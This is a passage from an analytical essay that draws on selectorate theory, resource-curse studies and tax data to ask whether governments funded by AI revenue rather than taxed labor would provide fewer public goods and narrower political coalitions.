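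A companion paper, *Who Rules?* (2025), uses the same data to examine how long regimes last. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarizes the results. An otherwise average regime with a single supporting group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year. With ten or more groups, the chance is below 4 percent, even if the total number of supporters is the same. Regimes with larger coalitions also last longer, and both results hold among autocracies alone. Causation could run partly the other way, since people have good reason to join a regime that looks secure.

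This seems to contradict selectorate theory, in which leaders last longest with small coalitions. For democracies the conflict is only apparent, because voters can remove a president while the regime survives. The conflict is harder to resolve for autocracies, where the leader and the regime often fall together. A larger coalition lowers the risk of a popular uprising but has no clear effect on the risk of a military coup, which suggests a partial explanation. A dictator who shrinks the coalition may save money on supporters but face a greater risk of an uprising. If AI made uprisings easier to stop, shrinking the coalition would be less dangerous for the dictator.

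### When a coalition shrinks

Countries with coalitions of different sizes also differ in wealth, history and much else. The claim about AI concerns what happens when a country's coalition shrinks, so the most relevant evidence would follow the same country over time.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2025) comes closest, although its main subject is how leaders change the longer they stay in office. In its model, a new leader gradually learns which supporters she trusts and drops the others, whereas in the original model she learns this at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she would trust half of the people she might recruit, and each year has a 30 percent chance of recognizing any one of those she wouldn't. A supporter then has a 15 percent chance of being dropped in the first year. The chance falls to about 4 percent after five years, because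 a supporter who is still there is probably someone she trusts, and to below 1 percent after ten.

Supporters who feel safe stay loyal for smaller rewards. They are also more willing to put down a revolt, so the leader has less need to placate everyone else. The model predicts that leaders provide less over time and that private goods make up a growing share of what they provide.

Melnick and his co-authors tested this on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Public goods and freedom of assembly both declined as leaders stayed in office longer, while the private share rose. The changes were small. Between a leader's first year and tenth, public goods fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries and years typically differ. When the comparison was limited to the same leader at different times, only the results for assembly and torture remained statistically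 significant. Government spending on health, education and defense also tended to fall with time in office, but the declines were not statistically significant.

The overall pattern fits Zeilberger's point that insecure supporters cost more.

The same regressions include the new index of W, measured a year earlier. They also control for each country's permanent characteristics, so the estimates reflect changes within countries over time. A rise in W from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, is associated with an increase of 0.4 standard deviations in public goods and 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly. The private share of benefits falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

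These effects are much larger than those of time in office, but about four fifths of the effect of W on total benefits comes from freedom of assembly, which the paper's measure adds to public and private goods. This is unsurprising, because the index of W already counts independent opposition parties, and governments that tolerate those usually tolerate meetings too. The measure of public goods concerns how equally people of different political groups can use public services, so a government that gave everyone equally little would score well.

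The regressions also pool rises and falls in W, which means assuming that a country loses as much when its coalition contracts as it gains when the coalition expands. That may not be true. Schools and hospitals remain after a coup, and people who are used to pensions may defend them, but a new dictator can ban meetings immediately. Other tests examine what makes coalitions grow or shrink. In one, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders tend to shrink the coalition when they fear a coup and enlarge it when they fear a revolt. In much of the argument about AI, a smaller coalition is likewise the result to be explained.

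It is fairly clear that countries with high W scores provide more public goods. It is still unclear whether coalition size has an effect separate from democracy, because both indexes of W consist of features that most people would call democratic. The 2022 index's better performance among autocracies supports the theory, but the wide variation that Knutsen and colleagues found there is a reason for caution.

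None of these tests isolates the countries where W fell and follows what their governments did next. Even a good study of past cases would mostly cover leaders who banned parties or canceled elections, since the indexes record those changes. A ruling general who replaced six of his twelve commanders with AI would have the same W score as before. The experts behind the newer data might notice, but they would still list "military officers" among his supporters as long as the other six mattered.

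## Government revenue that needs no workers

In the basic model, government revenue is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what the leader does. Real governments get much of their money by taxing people's work, and people produce more when they can read, travel and stay healthy. A general who doesn't care about the nurse outside his coalition may still pay for her training, because he will later tax her earnings.

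Bueno de Mesquita and Smith include government revenue that needs no workers in the selectorate model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. They were writing about oil and foreign aid, but their work is the part of selectorate theory closest to the argument about AI.

### Public goods that partly pay for themselves

In the extended model, total revenue is

R + Nrφ(g).

R stands for *free resources*, government revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil rents or foreign aid. The rest of the government's revenue comes from taxing a share r of what its N residents produce. Each resident produces φ(g), which grows with the amount of public goods g.

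A unit of public goods still costs p dollars, but it also brings in some tax. The leader cares about the *net price*, which is the cost minus the extra revenue. In a made-up example, a unit costs $1,000 and makes citizens productive enough to pay $600 more in tax, so its net price is $400. If AI did the citizens' work and they had no earnings left to tax, the unit would bring in no extra revenue and its net price would be $1,000.

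With the benefit functions from the worked example, the leader's best mix is

g/z = (W/aq)²,

where q is the net price and a is the loyalty norm, as before. Because q is squared, a rise from 400 to 1,000 cuts the ratio of public to private goods by a factor of (1,000/400)² = 6.25. The leader still needs the same number of supporters from the same selectorate. Only the source of the money has changed.

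How much this hurts people outside the coalition depends on the coalition's size. The table extends the worked example, again with S at 1,000,000 and d at 0.5. Total revenue is the same in both columns, because free resources make up for the lost taxes.

| Coalition size (W) | Share of revenue spent on public goods if each unit brings in $600 of tax | Share if it brings in nothing |
|---|---|---|
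| 500,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 8% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.7% |

A leader with half a million essential supporters builds roads because those supporters want them, and the extra tax revenue is a secondary benefit. A leader with only a thousand essential supporters builds most roads for the tax revenue they generate, and cuts the share of the budget spent on them by four fifths once that revenue is gone. But a government that AI had made ten times richer could spend a smaller share of its budget on public goods and still provide more of them.

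The example also assumes that every public good stops paying for itself, which is too pessimistic. AI companies would still need power grids and courts that enforce contracts, and a government that taxed those companies would have reason to provide both. The return on schools and clinics would disappear. The model can't show spending shift between these two kinds of public goods, because it treats all public goods as a single amount.

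### Buying off a revolt or preventing one

In the extended model, public goods also help people revolt. This is most true of *coordination goods*, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which let people learn that others are angry too and arrange to meet them.

The leader now faces a revolutionary as well as a challenger. The revolutionary promises a democracy with a winning coalition of half the population. Citizens rebel if the chance of getting this outweighs the downsides of trying. The leader is in danger when the coalition is mid-sized, because citizens have strong reason to rebel but can't organize when it is very small, and are fairly content when it is large, though they could organize. In the paper's numerical example, a country of 10,000 people, revolt is a credible threat when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members.

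A leader in that range can provide more public goods until people no longer want to revolt, or cut coordination goods until people are unable to revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these responses expansion and contraction.

Expanding public goods raises output and tax revenue, but it weakens the loyalty norm, because supporters who get more of their benefits from public goods have less to lose by defecting. Cutting public goods makes supporters more loyal but shrinks the economy, because people who can't communicate or gather freely also find it harder to do business. In the numerical example, the leader prefers to cut public goods if the coalition has fewer than about 494 members and to expand them if it has more.

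Free resources such as oil favor contraction because the money keeps coming in when the rest of the economy shrinks, so the leader loses less by closing newspapers. Oil money also makes citizens harder to buy off. They see little of it under a small coalition but would share in it under a democracy, so the revolutionary's promise is worth more to them. In the paper's simulations, more free resources usually meant that leaders faced a credible revolt across a wider range of coalition sizes and chose contraction across more of that range.

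Cutting public goods then makes it easier to shrink the coalition. Supporters normally resist a purge because any of them might be its victim. After the cuts, they are worse off and get more of their benefits as private goods. A purge is just as risky for them, but those who keep their places gain more from it, so supporters resist less. People outside the coalition have no reason to defend it, because the leader has already cut public goods to the level that prevents a revolt, and within this range that level doesn't depend on the coalition's size.

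A leader who buys off the public with public goods tends to end up enlarging her coalition. While the coalition is small, she has to pay for private goods for its members as well as public goods for everyone else. If she enlarges it, she can satisfy both groups with the same public goods, such as roads.

A government that drew its revenue from AI could therefore end up with a smaller winning coalition even if AI replaced no commanders. In this model, only a threat of revolt would start this process. AI surveillance might remove that threat, and the leader could then neglect the public without having to respond to it.

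### Tests on oil and aid

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the argument about public goods on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index of coordination goods combines a civil liberties rating, the number of radios per 1,000 people, the number of general strikes, and whether figures on the government's tax revenue were available. They measured the threat of revolt by comparing the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions with the number five years earlier.

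In countries with the smallest winning coalitions and rising unrest, oil exports or aid worth 10% of GDP were associated with a fall in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation over the next five years. This revenue made no significant difference in countries with the largest coalitions.

The theory also predicts that free resources shouldn't matter when unrest is falling. This prediction failed for oil, whose estimated effect was statistically significant in those years and at least as large as in other years. Autocrats with oil may restrict speech and assembly whether or not they fear a revolt.

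The index treats general strikes as a sign of freedom, but a country that depends on oil might have few strikes because it has few large workplaces. This weakness would be worse in a study of AI, since an automated economy would score badly for the same reason, even if its government had banned nothing.

The tests on institutions cover up to 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. In countries with fairly small coalitions and rising unrest, oil worth 10% of GDP was associated with a drop of only about 0.02 over five years in W, the measure of coalition size. This is equivalent to one country in twelve losing a single point on the four-point checklist behind W. Aid had no significant effect in countries with the smallest coalitions, but it was associated with democratization where W was above about 0.3.

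In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, for leaders with the smallest coalitions, non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk of losing power, and oil worth 10% of GDP cut it by about a fifth. Neither helped leaders with the largest coalitions. The oil result is fragile because it lost statistical significance when they added aid to the regression, which also reduced the number of observations by about a quarter.

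They also found support for the premise that coordination goods help people organize. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a one-step improvement in press freedom, such as from "not free" to "partially free", was associated with a slightly larger increase in protest than a serious earthquake was. They used earthquakes for comparison because leaders cannot predict them and act in advance.

One of the 2010 tests compared each country with itself over time, unlike the earlier tests. Here, oil alone was no longer associated with a smaller winning coalition. But when protest grew in oil-rich countries with small coalitions, those coalitions tended to shrink, as the theory predicts. This pattern did not appear for aid or for non-tax revenue as a whole. The cause may therefore be something particular to oil rather than the fact that the money needs no workers. If so, the result may not carry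 over to AI.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They follow OpenAI in defining AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that states, companies and other powerful actors care about ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the actors' hold on power.

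The intelligence curse is mainly the loss of a state's economic reason to invest in its people. Once most of a state's revenue comes from AI, it gains more by helping AI companies build better systems than by supporting schools or small businesses. A generous state might even put itself at a disadvantage, since the taxes that paid for its generosity would fall largely on AI companies competing with those of other states.

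Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one in oil states, partly because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy. But they think it can be avoided. Norway, already a well-run democracy when it found oil, has shared the wealth widely. They want to strengthen democratic institutions in advance and to build AI that makes individuals more productive and stays under their control.

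The examples in *The Intelligence Curse* prove little by themselves. As one reader commented, Norway and the Congo, the example of failure, differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The idea that a large coalition protects people has better support, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found the same pattern for coordination goods across about a hundred countries.

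Those tests give less support to the essays' main prediction, that states will stop paying for schools, welfare and other things that keep people productive, because they concern civil liberties and the means of organizing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention in a note that measures of health did not depend strongly on free resources. On that evidence, a small-coalition government funded by AI would be more likely to restrict the press than to cut health care.

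### How much revenue comes from labor

Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold will be that government revenue sources start to look less like those of a typical rich country and more like those of Saudi Arabia, which by their figures gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

Judged by the sources of tax revenue, governments' shift away from relying on workers hasn't begun. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions and personal income tax supplied 49% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, compared with 11.9% from corporate income tax. In all 29 countries that provided a breakdown, most of the personal income tax came from employees' pay. In the European Union, taxes on labor made up 51.5% of tax revenue in 2024, and the European Commission (2026) attributes that year's rise in the overall tax take largely to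 a stronger reliance on labor taxes.

The US federal government depends on labor even more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that taxes on labor, including taxes on pensions, bring in about three quarters of federal tax revenue. Payroll taxes account for 36% and individual income taxes for 49%, and only about a fifth of individual income tax revenue comes from business and investment income.

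US corporate income tax receipts have fallen, whereas they should be rising if AI companies were already replacing workers as a source of government revenue. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, these receipts fell by $88 billion, or 30%, while income and payroll taxes together rose by $151 billion. The American Action Forum, a think tank, attributes the fall in its *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report May 2026* (2026) to changes in business taxes, including larger deductions for certain investments. Corporate income taxes have also declined over the longer term, from 3.5% of US GDP in 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*.

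Poorer countries tax wages less. On average, low- and middle-income countries raise more than half of their tax revenue by taxing goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. But people mostly pay those taxes out of their earnings, so mass unemployment would erode this revenue too unless someone replaced the lost income.

### What AGI would do to the tax base

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do any job if given enough of it. He distinguishes work that is essential for continued growth, such as producing energy, from work that isn't, such as live performance. Computers eventually take on every kind of essential work, although people may keep working alongside them. People may also keep some of the nonessential work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

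Before AGI, more computers make workers more valuable, because each needs the other. Afterwards, output is simply the sum of what computers and people produce. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, so wages stop growing while output rises with computing power. Labor's share of national income can't exceed

H/(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's total computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work. As Q grows, the share falls toward zero.

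That could be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵, so computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match them. Much less growth would be enough if computers can do a job with far less computing power than a brain uses, which seems likely for many jobs.

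Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers worries about the tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign their taxes in response.

Even if labor's share fell to almost nothing, total wages in Restrepo's model would be no lower than before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. This assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with data centers for land and electricity, wages could fall, though he thinks the scope for this is limited. Some groups of workers could also lose a great deal, especially if AI suddenly learned to do their jobs.

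The net-price argument depends on how much extra tax a public good brings in, not on labor's share of revenue. If training still raises the nurse's pay by as much as it used to, it still brings the general $600 and its net price is still $400, even if taxes from her and everyone else have become a tiny part of his budget. The net price rises only if training raises her pay by less than it used to. In Restrepo's model, her pay depends on how much computing power it would take to replace her, so training raises her pay if it prepares her for work that takes more computing power to automate.

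A falling labor share is therefore weaker evidence for the intelligence curse than it seems. The model assumes the general wants every dollar he can get, but a real general with a full treasury might not bother to run schools and tax offices for a tiny amount of extra revenue.

### Owners of AI as essential supporters

The comparison with oil also assumes that the government can collect the money. Korinek and Lockwood describe a possible later stage in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centers and power plants. Such companies would report little profit, pay few wages and sell little to consumers, so today's taxes would raise little from them. The government would lose its revenue from workers without gaining a replacement. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI output and argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the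 incentive to do so.

How much a government could collect would depend partly on who controlled the AI. A ruler who owns an oil field can sell the oil abroad and hire a different operator if the present one causes trouble. AI revenue would depend on chips, electricity and data centers, and private companies control much of that infrastructure. In Restrepo's model, most of the economy's income eventually goes to the owners of computing power.

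Paying taxes wouldn't by itself make these owners members of the winning coalition, just as it doesn't make the nurse a member. But if three companies supplied most of the government's revenue, they could leave the treasury short of money by moving their data centers abroad or arranging to report no profit, which no single nurse could do. If the general then couldn't pay his commanders, the companies' owners would be as essential to him as the commanders are.

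A government that gets its revenue from AI might therefore add a few people to its small coalition. The public would gain little from that directly, since a coalition of fifteen has hardly more use for public goods than a coalition of twelve. The AI owners would probably ask for power plants and secure property rights before schools.

In a democracy, the owners could bargain for lower taxes by threatening to build elsewhere, but they couldn't remove a president who kept the support of 40 million voters. The winning coalition would stay the same size but have less money to share.

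The general could instead seize the data centers, which would make AI revenue much more like oil revenue. This would be risky now because the engineers might leave and foreign suppliers might refuse to sell him new chips. If AI could run the data centers without the engineers, he would only have to worry about the suppliers. The owners would then lose their leverage over him, much as the tank commander did.

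## Evidence from oil, aid and taxation

Most research on oil and politics starts from European history rather than selectorate theory. Kings who needed money had to bargain with the people they taxed, and parliaments grew out of that bargaining. If oil revenue lets rulers skip the bargaining, citizens of oil states should have less say in how they are governed. The same might happen to citizens of a state that gets its revenue from AI.

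### Oil and democracy across countries

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for factors including income, the earlier democracy score and the Muslim share of the population.

Each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a drop of about 0.035 points in a country's democracy score. For a country like Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria, where fuel exports were around 45% of GDP, that amounts to a drop of about 1.5 points. New oil also raises incomes, which favors democracy in these estimates, so the net drop is smaller. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income had previously been $800 per person, but by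 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil. Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, and other farm exports had no clear effect. This fits the worry that governments become less accountable when their revenue doesn't depend on many workers, since farming employs far more people than drilling. But money from farm exports also goes mostly to private growers rather than the government, so the comparison can't show whether the number of workers or who receives the money matters.

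Ross also tried to find out how oil makes countries less democratic. Countries that relied more on taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic a year later, and accounting for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Accounting for military spending shrank it by 6%. Low taxes might therefore explain about a sixth of oil's effect, but this evidence is shaky because the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead.

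But Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. In some of their estimates, oil was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals individually, and found that democracy tended to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them.

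### Who kept the oil money

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found strong evidence of a curse after the late 1970s but not before.

Part of their argument is that two centuries of data contain much less information than they seem to. No country produced $100 worth of oil per resident until Mexico did in 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

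They also point out that governments used to receive much less of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies known as the Seven Sisters controlled most of the oil outside the West and kept most of the surplus. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate, nationalization raised the government's share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

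Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. The oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which is why Haber and Menaldo saw so few signs of a resource curse when they examined them one by one. But the other countries moved much further toward democracy, and without that comparison, the oil states' progress can't show whether oil held them back.

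The size of the effect is uncertain. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because they lack reliable data on when each government nationalized its oil. Democracy also spread through much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, so the evidence may mainly show that oil helped dictators stay in power while others fell.

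Oil wells eventually run down, so researchers can also test whether countries become more democratic as they lose oil. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after it. Before the peak, democracy in these countries followed the group's general trend. It then began to rise, and after 15 years it was about 9 points out of 100 above that trend. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, but smaller and not statistically significant for those that peaked earlier. This difference fits the nationalization explanation.

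Other changes happened in roughly the order the theory predicts. Government revenue began to fall a year after oil production peaked, and protests for democracy became more common over the next six or seven years. State violence didn't increase in response. Something other than oil could have caused these changes, but it would have to have affected the countries in different years, each time just as oil production began to decline. This is probably the best evidence that the money itself matters. Even so, the countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

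Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counts hundreds of studies since 2001, and attempts to pool or repeat them mostly find some harm from resource wealth. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, statistically combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied considerably by region and by a country's institutions. Prichard reran existing tests with better data on government revenue and also found support for a curse. For AI, the relevant quantity is how much a government relies on money other than taxes. Prichard's working paper, *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, points out that the main theories of the curse also concern this reliance, which earlier studies often failed to measure.

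Smith and Waldner disagree with most of this in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that the curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had a mixed record. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive. There is a hint of the regional pattern in Ross's original results, where setting the Arabian Peninsula apart cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, although the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

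Recent work leans somewhat toward the doubters. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review that also covers economic growth and conflict, notes that studies better suited to finding causes have challenged the idea of a curse. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts, but Guyana has only been producing oil since 2019, so it is early to say.

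### Mayors with money from elsewhere

Towns in the same country share a constitution, a legal system and usually a culture. If one town gets more outside money than another for an arbitrary reason, any difference in how their mayors behave is probably due to the money.

Brazil's federal government gives each municipality an amount that depends on its population bracket, so a town just above an arbitrary threshold gets noticeably more than a town just below it. It also audits the books of randomly chosen towns. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) used the thresholds to estimate the effect of the extra money and the audits to measure corruption.

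A 10% increase in transfers had these effects:

- The share of towns with corruption, broadly defined, rose by 4.7 percentage points.
- The share with severe violations rose by 7.3 points.
- The share of the mayor's opponents who had a college degree fell by 2.7 points.
- The mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

So mayors with more outside money stole more often and won more often. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see what the town provides but not what the mayor steals. The public goods a mayor provides are

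g = θ(τ − r),

where τ is the budget, r is what the mayor steals and θ is the mayor's competence. Voters don't know r, so they guess it and judge competence from what they see. Suppose competence is really 1, the budget is $10 million and voters expect the mayor to steal $1 million. If he steals $2 million, they see $8 million of public goods where they expected $9 million, and conclude that he is 11% less competent than he is. If the budget is $20 million, the same extra theft leaves $18 million instead of $19 million, and he looks only 5% less competent. A bigger budget makes theft harder to notice. It also attracts candidates who are more interested in stealing, which gives the mayor weaker opponents.

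The data support the model's more specific prediction that voters punish exposed corruption less in towns with larger transfers. But residents may still gain from the money. Brollo and colleagues cite Litschig's finding that larger transfers in the 1980s raised spending on schools and improved literacy.

In this model, a larger budget causes the problem whether the extra money comes from taxes or elsewhere. Testing whether the source matters requires comparing the effects of equal amounts of tax and non-tax revenue.

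Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, did this in Colombia, where municipalities run schools, clinics and water supplies. Some receive oil royalties, which rise and fall with the world oil price, and all can tax property. From time to time a central agency reassesses a municipality's property values, which sharply raises its tax revenue. Local politicians have little control over the timing. Both kinds of revenue therefore change for reasons that have little to do with how well the town is run.

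Extra property tax revenue raised school enrollment and water quality, and made it more likely that all poor residents had health insurance. The same amount of extra oil royalties had roughly no effect on any of these, even though the law required towns to spend royalties on these services until they met certain targets. The effects of tax money were at least ten times as large. Extra royalties did clearly make it more likely that a watchdog agency would prosecute the mayor and other top officials, find them guilty and remove them from office.

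Martínez checked other explanations. The towns with oil also improved their services when their tax revenue rose, so they were able to spend money well. The royalties still hadn't improved services after seven years, so the towns hadn't been saving them for large projects that take longer to show results.

Selectorate theory has trouble explaining this. A Colombian mayor faces the same voters whether the money comes from landowners or from oil wells, so the size of the winning coalition is the same. The theory therefore predicts that the mayor will spend a peso already in the treasury the same way whatever its source. The free-resources model doesn't explain it either, because in that model the leader cares about how much *future* tax a school will bring in, not who paid for it.

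Martínez suggests that people monitor the spending of taxes they paid more closely because they know more or care more about that money. His evidence for this explanation is weaker. Protests about public services became more likely when tax revenue rose and less likely when royalties rose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Colombian mayors also can't serve consecutive terms, so any pressure from voters has to come through something other than the mayor's immediate re-election.

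Other comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. Martínez cites a study by Gadenne in which Brazilian towns improved their school buildings after joining a program to improve tax collection, but not after receiving larger transfers. He also cites a contrary result from Borge and colleagues, who found that income from hydroelectric power made Norwegian towns' spending less wasteful than other additional revenue did.

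### Asking people to pay

If taxation makes people more attentive to politics, taxing a population for the first time should increase its political activity. Jonathan Weigel tested this in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, 2020). The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods among the 356 in Kananga, a large city. Most residents had never had a tax collector come to their door.

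The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, which Weigel measured by whether people came to a town hall meeting or handed in an evaluation of the government, rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Participating cost people roughly a day's household income in time and travel.

Only about one owner in nine paid, so the increase in participation can't have come from large numbers of new taxpayers trying to protect their money. Being asked to pay may have been enough to convince people that the government was worth dealing with. Paler's 2013 experiment in Indonesia, as Martínez summarizes it, also found people more willing to hold the government accountable when it taxed them.

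Neither experiment shows that the government then behaved better. Both are also about people starting to think of themselves as taxpayers, whereas in the AI scenario people who have paid taxes and voted all their lives would stop paying them. They might go on voting and complaining out of habit, and perhaps their children would too.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

Norway and Botswana are usually cited as countries that escaped the resource curse. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (2024) attributes much of their prosperity to good use of resource income. Botswana is in some ways the more impressive case because its resource exports were larger relative to its economy. In 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data, while Norway's fuel exports were worth 13%.

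Norway and Botswana both had elections before they had oil or diamond wealth. Norway had been a democracy for generations when drillers found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and its first big diamond mine opened in 1971. The Gulf monarchies had very little government before the middle of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner add that the Arabian Peninsula had no peasantry and no class of large landlords, so there were few organized groups for a ruler to bargain with.

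Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses winning coalitions to explain why it might matter whether a country gets oil before or after its ruler's power is limited. In his model, rulers accept limits only when they need the support of people who are in a position to withhold it. If a ruler already faces firm limits when the oil arrives, he has to spend the money in ways that suit a broad coalition, and the limits survive. Without such limits, he can use the oil money to buy the few supporters he needs, and then has no reason ever to accept limits. Wiens concludes that advising an oil dictator to set up better institutions is mostly futile, because the oil has removed his reason to do it.

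Some direct evidence supports this. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of countries that had none but had looked similar beforehand. In most cases democracy was lower in the long run, but countries that were already very democratic suffered no harm. Stronger institutions also seem to increase the economic benefits of resource income, according to a study of 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa by Hodler, Lechner and Raschky (2023), cited in *Margin Play* (2026).

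But pre-existing institutions can't fully explain the outcomes. Mexico and Indonesia were long-standing dictatorships and major oil producers, and both became democratic around the end of the last century. Venezuela became a lasting democracy in 1958, decades after it came to depend on oil, and Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably paid for that democracy. Wiens's account implies that all three transitions should have been very unlikely. Venezuela's democracy broke down after about forty years, though many people would have called it firmly entrenched before then, so it may be hard to tell in advance which institutions are firm enough.

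The Gulf may also be a misleading example. Smith and Waldner argue that its small coastal monarchies are a case of survivorship bias. Larger neighbors absorbed many small principalities elsewhere. If the Gulf monarchies remained separate states partly because of their oil, the data include small monarchies with oil but leave out those without it, which makes oil look more favorable to monarchy than it is. Once they correct for this, they find no evidence of a political curse.

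### From oil to AI

If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalization, oil did little harm to democracy while private companies kept most of the profits. Private companies also own most of today's AI, so the danger would grow if a government took them over or taxed away most of their surplus. But a government would have to do one of these things to share the wealth widely.

The Seven Sisters oil companies couldn't move their wells when governments changed the terms of their concessions, whereas AI companies can threaten to build elsewhere. That threat restrains the government, but it mostly benefits the companies. If paying taxes gives people political influence, AI companies would have most of the influence in a country where they paid most of the taxes.

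Unlike oil money, foreign aid comes from donors who may care how the recipient governs. They can demand elections or audits and stop paying if they don't get them. This may be why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that aid did less than oil to shrink winning coalitions. An AI company might also make demands in return for its taxes, but it has no obvious reason to ask for free elections.

The results from Colombia and Congo depend much less on oil itself. If people watch a government more closely when it spends their money, it shouldn't matter whether its other income comes from a royalty on oil or a tax on computing. The Colombian result is particularly worrying for democracies, because those mayors were elected and the extra money still didn't improve schools or water.

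Norway was a long-established democracy when its oil revenue arrived, as many other countries will be when AI revenue comes. But its example is less reassuring than it looks, because Norwegians kept working and paying taxes. The government puts its oil income into an investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year, so it still needs its citizens' money. No rich democracy has yet tried to do without tax revenue from its citizens.

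A government could try to keep people interested by paying the AI money out to them, as Alaska does with some of its oil income, and then taxing part of it back. People might guard that money as closely as their wages, or they might see it as the government's money passing briefly through their accounts. Neither experiment settles this, because the people in Kananga were asked for money they had earned.

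## What workers and conscripts won in the past

The worry about AI depends on the claim that ordinary people gained the vote, schools and pensions because those in power needed them as workers or soldiers, or feared that they would revolt. If elites had other reasons for sharing power, people would lose less by becoming dispensable. The evidence is strongest for the fear of revolt and weakest for the need for workers, which AI would affect most directly.

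### Why elites gave people the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, a rich elite gave the vote to people who were likely to raise its taxes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite couldn't have kept its power by handing out some money instead, because the poor had no reason to believe the money would keep coming.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't organize, but occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, they can overthrow the government. The elite can respond by taxing itself and sharing out the money, but it will stop once the danger has passed. Or it can give the poor the vote, and they will then set the taxes every year.

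Let y be a poor person's yearly income, T the most that taxes on the rich could add to it, and r the yearly income that the same person could expect after a revolution. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and d the discount factor, as before. The poor will settle for money without votes if

y + T(1 − d(1 − q)) ≥ r.

The term d(1 − q) reflects the quiet years, when the elite would pay nothing.

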